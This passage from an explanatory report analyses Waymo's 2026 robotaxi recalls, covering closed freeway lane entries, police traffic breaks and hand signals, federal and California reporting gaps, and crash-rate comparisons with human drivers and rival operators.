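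The two faults can reinforce each other. Planners commonly compare possible paths by giving each a penalty. In the invented example below, braking hard behind the truck has a penalty of 40 points. The penalty for moving into the next lane is a fixed number of points multiplied by the software's confidence that the lane is closed.

| Penalty for a closed lane | Confidence that it is closed | Expected penalty | Cheaper option |
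|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 | Enter the lane |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | Brake |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | Enter the lane |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | Brake |

In the first row, the software's estimated probability that the lane is closed is 100%, but the car enters it anyway because the penalty for doing so is too low. Raising the penalty to 100 keeps the car out in that case, but not when the estimated probability is only 30%. A penalty of 200 keeps it out at 30% too, but makes other cars brake hard on a freeway whenever the estimated probability that the next lane is closed is above 20%.

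A human driver might also swerve into a closed lane to avoid a crash, but would then slow down and look for a way out. A Waymo that kept driving at speed had a problem other than wrong priorities: it either had not detected that it was in a closed lane or had no suitable response to being there.

### What the June update changed

Waymo promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols" in the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June. The amended version is more specific and lists six changes.

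Waymo improved its software's recognition of freeway construction zones but did not explain how. It is unclear whether the new software detects cones from further away, gives more weight to signs and arrow boards, or groups widely spaced cones better.

It also changed the software to rank construction zones more appropriately against other freeway hazards. In the example above, the closed lane would get a higher penalty.

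A car now slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, before it is certain. At a firm braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 106 metres to stop from 65 mph and about 16 metres from 25 mph. Slowing down gives workers more time to get clear and makes any collision less severe, but it doesn't keep the car out of the zone.

The same detection also triggers an improved response to authorised emergency vehicles. Police had to chase the car during Slade's ride, which shows why this was needed. Waymo has not said whether the new response is to stop, pull over or follow the officer's directions.

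The other two changes concern Waymo's operations. The company now does more to identify planned construction zones and to keep its cars from entering them, which could be as simple as removing a ramp from the map for the night. These changes would have helped in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, and they don't depend on the car recognising cones.

Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a freeway construction zone. This can help a car leave the zone, but it is too slow to stop a car from entering. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 950 feet in the ten seconds an agent might take to join, understand the scene and reply.

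The company began the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. The first cars to return presumably already had the new software, although this is not in the notice.

### Why the cars went in again

The November recall notice lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. According to The Straits Times, Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. As of 20 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and had not publicly said which part of the June update had failed, so what follows is inference.

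Recognition is the most likely weak point, because most of the other changes depend on it. If the software doesn't recognise a closed lane, it can't rank the closure above other hazards, slow down, switch to the new response to police vehicles or ask for help. The fact that a car could keep driving in the closed lane also suggests a recognition failure, though the car might have detected the closure and continued because it could find no safe gap in the traffic.

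Separately, the advance information about closures could have been wrong or missing. Crews sometimes start early, finish late or close a different lane from the one they announced, and nobody can announce a closure for a crash or a burst water main in advance. Without knowing how many of the 11 closures were planned, an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo missed information it could have had.

The priorities may also still have been wrong for a combination of hazards that Waymo had not tested. Or a later software release may have undone part of the fix, since one had caused Waymo's school-bus defect. There is no public evidence that this happened on the freeways.

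Remote assistance is the least likely explanation for why the cars entered, because they did not need anyone's approval to do so. It could help explain how far they drove once inside, but Waymo has not published those distances.

The update may have worked for a while, since the November notice lists no entries in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October. However, 1 October may only be the date Waymo's review began. The cars also had new roads to drive after freeway service started in Austin in September. The November recall covers sixth-generation vehicles as well as older ones, but it is not known whether any sixth-generation vehicles entered a closed lane.

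### Three cars near Burlingame

Press accounts differ on the best-known autumn incident, in which three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Jonathan Groveman, a California DMV spokesman quoted by Associated Press (2026), dates the incident to 5 November, the day before another Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break. Rivers puts the two events in the same order, but also reports, from the recall notice, that three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, places the Burlingame entries in the previous week. That would fit 9 November, but KQED puts the traffic break in the same week, so its wording is too loose to settle the date.

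There may have been two groups of cars, one on 5 November, which Waymo would have counted among the first eight, and another on 9 November, or there may have been one group and someone got the date wrong. A single group on 9 November seems slightly more likely, because the DMV issued its order two days later and would have had good reason to mention all six cars if six had entered closures within a week. But Groveman's date is specific, and only DMV or Waymo records could settle this.

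The accounts also differ on whether this was one event. Groveman described a single incident, while *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that the cars entered on separate occasions. Both can be true if the three cars reached the same closure at different times, and the DMV counted one incident while Waymo counted three. In that case, a gap of half an hour between cars would have given Waymo time to warn the second and third.

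### Stopped behind the cones

A car that stops in a closed freeway lane can endanger its passengers, the road crew and other drivers, although stopping is often the obvious response on a city street.

Trucks use the closed lane to reach the works, sometimes in reverse, and their drivers do not expect to meet a parked taxi. Crews commonly leave a clear stretch between the taper and the first workers, so that a driver who crashes through the cones has room to stop. A robotaxi parked there takes up some of that room, and another vehicle that breaks through may hit the taxi and push it towards the crew.

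Passengers may also get out, with machinery on one side and fast traffic on the other. Anyone who comes to retrieve the car has to cross the same area.

Leaving the closure after stopping is also hard. At a fairly strong acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs nearly ten seconds and 141 metres to reach 65 mph. It can either build up speed inside the closure, where people may be working, or pull out slowly between the cones and rely on drivers behind to brake.

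But continuing at speed is worse than any of this when workers are nearby. A better response would be to slow to little more than walking pace at the first clear sign of a closure, keep well away from people and machinery, and stop before reaching them. The car could then wait until someone who can speak to the crew finds it a way out. Waymo's June update moved its cars in this direction by making them slow down and giving them more remote help. The car would be much safer if it recognised the closure a few hundred metres earlier, when it would only have to merge as other drivers do.

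### A police car weaving across the freeway

On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a California Highway Patrol "traffic break", in which one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this leaves a stretch of road ahead empty so officers can remove debris or clear a crash.

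The video shows the Waymo trying to drive past. According to Rivers, it briefly used the shoulder before police blocked its way. No source reports a collision.

A traffic break closes every lane of a freeway but leaves most of the road empty. If a single patrol car weaves across four lanes at 30 mph and takes nine seconds to cross from one side to the other, it returns to an outside lane 18 seconds after leaving it. A car going 15 mph faster needs less than five seconds to move from 50 feet behind the patrol car to 50 feet ahead. A planner that treats the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle will therefore find plenty of room to overtake, and might even rate passing as safer than following.

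Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one. He was confused, but when he saw an officer swerving in front of him with lights flashing, he slowed down and stayed behind. He argues that much of driving is social behaviour of this kind, and that it will be the hardest part for robotaxis to learn. The example partly supports him, but it also suggests a simple rule that would have worked here without deep understanding: never overtake a police car that is moving slowly across several lanes with its lights on.

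The June update may not have applied to this situation. Waymo described the improved response to emergency vehicles as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can take place far from any road works. No public information shows whether the car asked for remote help or had time to.

### An officer hidden by traffic

Recall 26E087 stemmed from a collision six months earlier, on 8 May 2026. Officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and one of them signalled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies.

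The car detected the officer, recognised the signal and obeyed it, the steps one would expect to be difficult. Once the officer was out of view, the software behaved as though the instruction no longer applied. A 60-foot truck crossing a junction at 15 mph hides whatever is behind it for about three seconds. A human driver would assume the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait.

Officers do not always cancel their instructions clearly. They may turn to face another road, hand over to a colleague or leave when the traffic lights come back on. A car that remembered every "stop" until somebody cancelled it would therefore sometimes wait at an empty junction until a remote agent released it. The instruction could expire after, say, 30 seconds, which would be long enough for one truck to pass but perhaps not a long queue of them. Once it expired, the car could request help instead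 of setting off.

Hogan also points out that the person waving may not be a police officer. A car that wrongly obeys a stranger's signal to stop loses some time, but one that wrongly obeys a signal to cross on red may cause a crash. The car could therefore accept a signal to stop from almost anyone and require better evidence before obeying a signal to go.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September. The Straits Times reported that the company finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the collision. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle officers directing traffic.

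Waymo's safety committee met the day after the Bay Area entries in May and restricted freeway driving. Restricting driving at junctions in the same way would have been much harder, because a company cannot predict every junction where an officer may step into the road.

The update concerned intersections, and Waymo completed it the same day its car tried to pass the traffic break. Neither this fix nor the one in June seems to have covered police control of traffic on an open freeway.

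### Off the freeways

The California DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. He pointed out that the latest incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the 18 May incidents.

The order has no end date. Waymo must show that it has fixed the problems, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then decide whether the cars can return.

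Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and that it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume. The statement is accurate as far as anyone has reported, but it does not cover the junction collision of 8 May. It also doesn't quite address the DMV's concern about what might happen to workers.

Waymo also "temporarily restricted freeway operations" in its other markets to evaluate its performance, Associated Press reported. Hogan dates this national pause to 18 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, it was Waymo's second freeway pause since the 2025 launch. Counting the restrictions that followed the Phoenix entries in April, Waymo had limited freeway driving because of road works three times in eight months.

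The order bars only driverless testing on California freeways, although some reports said it barred all testing. Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel, but ordinary supervised driving may not provide the evidence the DMV wants. The whole fleet had 11 reported entries in 40 days. At that rate, a test fleet driving a hundredth as many freeway miles would have about one entry a year, so a few months without one would prove little. Waymo would learn much more by deliberately driving through known work zones, with a person ready to brake, and by replaying the 11 entries in simulation.

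The closed-lane recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. For now, its only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. In the standard's terms, Waymo has narrowed its operational design domain, which removes the highest speeds but does not correct how the software identifies closed lanes. City streets have closed lanes too, though cones there are usually closer together and a slower car can stop in a much shorter distance.

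When Rivers reported on the recalls on 30 November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy for closed lanes, and its cars were still off the freeways.

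## What public records show about frequency and severity

The public can count Waymo's 24 entries into closed freeway lanes and ramps only because the company filed recalls over them. No US agency publishes a running count of such entries, or of robotaxis that stop in traffic and cannot leave. Regulators designed their reporting rules around crashes, defects and taxi fares, so an event that causes no damage may take months to appear in the records, or never appear.

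### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was driving at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Under an amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or injure a pedestrian. They report lesser crashes monthly, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, a minimum the original order did not have. A robotaxi that knocks over traffic cones and scratches its bumper may now leave no federal record, and totals from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

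On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways on to US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reconstructs the next few minutes from Waymo's crash report. Four vehicles drove around the Waymo without trouble. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet on to the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

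Nothing hit the Waymo, but the federal order also covers crashes between other vehicles to which a robotaxi may have contributed.

In early March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area because of construction and braked abruptly, ending up diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until it was towed, and several cars had to swerve around it. There was no crash for Waymo to report, and the stop became public because the passenger described it on Reddit. The other car had also stopped in a dangerous place after reaching the limits of its operational design domain, but it is in the federal data only because another driver hit it.

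The companies write the crash narratives themselves. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from June 2026. The narrative gives the time as 2:53 am but redacts the day and street names, and it puts Scottsdale in California instead of Arizona. The Waymo was waiting at a red light when a speeding SUV hit it from behind. Waymo had to report the crash because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital. So a crash can rank among the most severe in the data but reveal almost nothing about how the robotaxi drives.

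### California's reports and the city's log

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long published two kinds of report from companies that test automated vehicles. The companies must report within ten days any collision that causes damage or injury, and must report each year how often the automated system disengaged during testing, either because it failed or because a test driver had to take over for safety. Both rules date from a time when nearly all automated driving was testing. The disengagement reports exclude driverless miles driven under a deployment permit, the permit under which Waymo carries most of its passengers. They would also omit a case where a car drove into a closed lane without detecting a problem and nobody was on board to intervene.

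The DMV proposed revised rules in April 2025 that would add reports of immobilised vehicles. These would fill part of the gap in records of stoppages, but would not cover a car that drives through a closed lane without getting stuck. An officer who saw such a car could issue one of the police notices that California introduced in July 2026, which the company must pass on to the DMV. Most closed-lane entries probably happen at night, when road crews do much of their freeway work, so whether an officer sees one is partly luck.

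The California Public Utilities Commission's data cover more than taxi trips. The commission also required Waymo to count its cars' stops during the December 2025 power cut. Waymo kept the locations and durations confidential, so outsiders cannot distinguish a car that blocked a tram from one stuck in a traffic jam.

The power cut also gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from a city's own log. San Francisco recorded 42 incidents, less than 3% of Waymo's 1,593 stops. Many of those stops may have been harmless, so this percentage may understate how complete the log was. But even if only one stop in ten obstructed anybody, the city would have logged only about a quarter of the obstructions, on an evening when robotaxis were getting a lot of attention.

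Waymo's safety page is unusually open for the industry, but it focuses on crashes. It compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers and links to data on individual crashes.

| Event | Did it require a federal crash report? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on US 101, October 2025 | Yes, because two other vehicles collided | Waymo's crash report |
| Stop on a Miami on-ramp, March 2026 | No | A passenger's post on Reddit |
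| School-bus violations in Austin | No | The school district's bus cameras |
| Stops in the San Francisco power cut | Not unless a crash followed | News coverage, then Waymo's answers to the utilities commission |
| 24 entries into closed freeway lanes and ramps | No | Passengers, the DMV and recall notices |

### Eight recalls since 2024

A recall notice usually describes a defect in more detail than any other public record, but the company largely controls when it appears. By law, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, not within five days of the first incident. Waymo (2024) explained that its first notice "serves to inform the public of a software update" that it had begun installing two months earlier.

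Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* called the school-bus recall the fourth in two years, and Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counted six by June 2026. Both counts match the filings. The table's last column gives the number of days from the first event Waymo or NHTSA listed to the recall filing.

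| Filed | Recall | Vehicles | Scene | Collisions | Injuries | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | 24E-013 | 444 | Pickup truck towed at an angle | 2 | None | 67 |
| 10 June 2024 | 24E-049 | 672 | Utility pole in an alley | 1 | None | 20 |
| 12 May 2025 | 25E-034 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | 16 | None | 890 |
| 10 December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | None | None | 79 |
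| 1 May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Flooded road | None reported | None | 11 |
| 12 June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | None | None | 62 |
| 19 November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | None | None | 49 |
| 19 November 2026 | 26E087 | 4,488 | Officers directing traffic | 1 | Not stated | 195 |

The first six rows come mainly from Waymo's filings, and NHTSA's letters supply the original dates of the two from spring 2026. Waymo did not say in its construction-zone filing whether there had been any crashes, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries. The last two rows rely on press summaries by Rivers, The Straits Times and AutoSpies.

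The number of vehicles in a filing is a poor measure of how serious the defect is, because it mostly reflects the size of Waymo's fleet, which grew roughly tenfold in under three years. In five of the eight cases, the whole fleet already had the new software when Waymo filed.

Four of these recalls concern scenes not discussed so far. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards at an angle that made it stick out into the next lane. A Waymo came up behind, mispredicted how the pickup would move, and hit it at a low relative speed. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo called the scene "exceptionally rare", which is plausible, but the fleet failed at it twice in one morning because both cars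 ran the same software. Because this defect caused contact, it also appears in the crash data. Platform Aeronaut has a copy of a federal report on one such collision that month, which lists the Waymo's speed as 23 mph.

The pole recall followed a single collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road and had no hard edge around it on the map, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. If so, the software detected the pole but underestimated that harm. Waymo corrected both the software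 and the map. The map correction would protect a car even if its perception system made the same mistake again.

Gates and chains account for 16 of the 20 collisions in the table. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 into collisions with "stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains", and soon cited seven of them, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo told the agency about nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to either the way the ADS detected the barrier or the way it responded to the detection. A chain across a driveway poses much the same problem as caution tape. Waymo had installed new software across its whole fleet by 26 December 2024. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but does not say it eliminated them. Waymo filed the recall more than four months later, to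 meet its "regulatory reporting obligations".

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places this in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries. The flaw was that, on higher-speed roads, the software could slow down for possibly impassable water without stopping. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from roads and weather with a high risk of flooding. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its filing because the company had not described a final remedy.

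The lists of events in these filings can also be incomplete, as with the school-bus citations that Waymo did not link to its defect. In the construction-zone notice, which NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that it had restricted freeway driving after considering the seven Bay Area entries "and other events". It did not say what the other events were, so the 24 entries are a minimum.

The collision behind the hand-signal recall may already be in the crash data. Platform Aeronaut has a copy of a Waymo report about a crash in Austin in May 2026, at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, set off again "after cross traffic cleared", and collided with a passenger car at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury. The month and the scene fit the recall, but the match can't be confirmed because the date and streets are redacted. If it is the same crash, the missing entry in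 the table would be "no reported injuries".

### Crashes while stopped

A writer at Understanding AI read the reports on 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026 and sorted them by what had happened. Each crash injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

His categories add up to 41 crashes out of 78 (53%) in which another road user hit a stationary Waymo. Of these, 24 happened at stop signs or traffic lights, four during a pick-up or drop-off, and one in a line of stopped cars. In the other 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some direction other than behind. In six more crashes, somebody ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding and may or may not have stopped completely. Including them raises the share to 60%.

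This is little evidence of bad stops, because a car waiting at a red light is doing what it should. Far fewer crashes involve a stop that looks questionable. They include the one on US 101, at least one where a Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco, and a couple in which it may have braked for something that was not there. In one of these, Waymo said the car had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle". Understanding AI nevertheless concludes that stopping in the wrong place, or for too long, is Waymo's main weakness. The numerical evidence for this is limited, but it is consistent with complaints from cities since 2022.

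Responsibility for such crashes is hard to assign. Smith, the legal scholar, suggested two tests to Understanding AI: whether it was lawful to stop there, and whether a taxi would have. The second is more lenient. In Denver in August 2026, two drivers blamed a Waymo for stopping suddenly for no apparent reason, but Waymo said it had yielded to a pedestrian. Police cited one of the drivers for following too closely, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Under traffic law, the driver behind is usually at fault, so a robotaxi that stops more often than people expect could be involved in many crashes but rarely be found at fault.

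One of the 78 crashes shows the danger of the opposite error to Cruise's, staying still for too long. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the vehicle. His foot was not broken. Staying still was a sensible first response, but a car should also have a quick way to move off a person once someone at the scene can say where that person is.

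No comparable count exists for work zones, because Understanding AI did not use them as a category. One could be made from the federal crash reports, since the form has a field for work zones, but someone would have to read each narrative to separate crashes where a Waymo drove through the cones from those where another driver hit a Waymo beside them.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's strongest evidence concerns its overall crash rate. Its most detailed peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's researchers compared its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, using police records adjusted upwards for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer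 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%.

Later releases have reported similar or larger reductions. With data to the end of 2025, Waymo claimed 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 83% fewer that set off an airbag, Understanding AI reports. Popa cites a 13-fold reduction (about 92%) in serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles. By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo's total mileage had passed 271 million by the end of June, so the September figure is probably based on a much larger sample than the peer-reviewed one.

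Waymo's own employees wrote the study, and peer reviewers do not usually rebuild a company's data. However, companies face penalties if they fail to report crashes to NHTSA, so hiding serious ones is risky. The choice of comparison matters more. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars with worn brakes, so a sober adult in a new car would be harder to beat. The average is still the right comparison for estimating how a city's injuries would change if Waymo replaced a typical mile of driving, but not for a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo tonight.

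The 2025 study also covers surface streets only. It cannot show how safe the cars are on freeways, where the closed-lane entries happened.

Independent checks are partial but mostly favourable to Waymo. Understanding AI read the 78 reports and found them consistent with Waymo's claims, since other drivers appeared to have caused most of the crashes. It identified only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might bear some responsibility. In that crash, in January 2026, the car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, faster than a human could have, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly there. The child had minor injuries, and two federal agencies are investigating.

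The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company had many more cars on the road.

Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion. Westword counts three fatal collisions involving a Waymo, and no one considered the Waymo at fault in any of them. Human drivers caused two by rear-ending another vehicle, and in the third a driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve about three deaths. Waymo's tally is about the same, but the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, and one more fatal crash would change the comparison a lot.

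### Safe on average, poor in odd scenes

A crash rate averages over everything a car does, and nearly all of that is ordinary driving, so a robotaxi can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly at cones and school buses. Its software never gets drunk, texts or falls asleep, so it will avoid many of the crashes that people have on ordinary roads, but this doesn't help it decide which side of a row of cones is closed.

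Even a high failure rate in work zones would only slightly reduce Waymo's overall safety advantage over human drivers. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would cover about 120 million miles in the 30 weeks from mid-April to early November 2026. If human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, a round figure close to published estimates, they would have 360 over that distance. Waymo would have about 65 if its rate is 82% lower. If all 24 closed-lane entries in that period had also ended in injury, Waymo's total would rise to 89, which is still 75% below the human figure.

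Most failures in unusual scenes also do not appear in the crash data, because a mistake only causes a crash if something is in the way. A closed lane is often empty for hundreds of metres, and most children do not step out from behind the bus as a car passes. The average therefore cannot show how much of the record is due to good driving and how much to empty roads.

Waymo's lower crash rate mainly benefits passengers and other road users across a whole city, but a car in a closed lane endangers the few people working there. Nearly 900 people, most of them drivers and passengers, died in US work zone crashes in 2023, and human drivers were responsible for almost all of these crashes. No study compares how often people and robotaxis enter a closed lane by mistake, and the public records don't show whether Waymo is better or worse than the average driver at avoiding this.

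### Twenty-four entries without a collision

Waymo reported no collision in any of the 24 freeway entries. This is reassuring, but 24 is a small number. If each entry had a probability *p* of ending in a collision, the probability of getting through all 24 without one would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. That falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The record is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a collision risk as high as 12% per entry, though the true risk may be far lower. Waymo would need about 300 entries without a collision to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

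The formula assumes that the entries were independent, like separate throws of a die. They were not, since 15 of the 24 happened on just three days. If several cars drove into the same closure on a quiet night, they all benefited from the same empty stretch of road. The calculation can be repeated with each such group counted as one event:

| How the entries are counted | Independent events | Upper limit on risk per event |
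|---|---|---|
| Every entry separately | 24 | 12% |
| Each of the three multi-car days as one event | 12 | 22% |
| The eight entries from 1 October to 6 November also as one event | 5 | 45% |

The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because eight entries over five weeks are unlikely to all involve the same closure. The middle row is more reasonable. It assumes the risk depends on the scene, so seven cars passing the same empty work site provide about as much evidence as one.

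The upper limit on the collision rate may be too high, because Waymo is unlikely to have overlooked a collision but may have missed some harmless entries. If there were 50 entries and no collisions, the limit would fall to about 6%, before any allowance for clustering. The limit also doesn't account for severity, since clipping a barrel and hitting a worker at 65 mph each count as one collision.

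The frequency of entries is harder to estimate because Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage. Its fleet drove roughly 23 million miles and had 11 entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The freeway share of that distance has to be guessed. If it was a tenth, there was one entry every 210,000 freeway miles, and if it was a fiftieth, there was one every 42,000.

Even the right mileage would answer only part of the question, since most freeway miles have no road works. To judge the software, we need to know how many closures the cars met. Eleven mistakes would be an error rate of about 0.1% if the cars met 10,000 closures, but more than 5% if they met 200. Waymo could probably estimate the number of closures from its own recordings and the states' lists of planned works. That number would be more useful than the rate of remote help requests, which the companies refused to give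 the Senate, but as far as the records show, nobody has publicly asked for it.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Comparisons between companies are weak because Waymo has driven much further than its US rivals and publishes more data. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none between August and the spring of 2026. Waymo had 78 serious crashes in some 100 million miles, or about 0.8 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive nearly four million miles before having no serious crashes would be surprising. Tesla's robotaxi fleet was small in that period, and many of its cars carried a safety monitor who could intervene.

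Tesla's crash reports have been more informative since the company stopped redacting their narratives in May 2026, but they cannot show how often its cars enter closed lanes without hitting anything. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

Zoox reports crashes under the same federal order and has also filed recalls. Its December 2025 recall covered 332 vehicles that might cross the centre line near junctions or stop in front of oncoming traffic. Understanding AI describes Zoox, Tesla and May Mobility as generally less transparent than Waymo. Waymo's list of known failures is therefore longer partly because it has driven more and disclosed more than its rivals.

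There is no public equivalent of NHTSA's crash file for the Chinese operators. The public learned of the fall into a pit in Chongqing from bystanders' videos, and of the mass stoppage in Wuhan from passengers and a police statement. Baidu's claim to have had no "liability accident" is hard to compare with the US data, which include crashes regardless of blame. If Waymo counted only the serious crashes for which it accepted liability, its count of 78 would fall to a handful or fewer, and might not include the crash in which a pickup fell from US 101.
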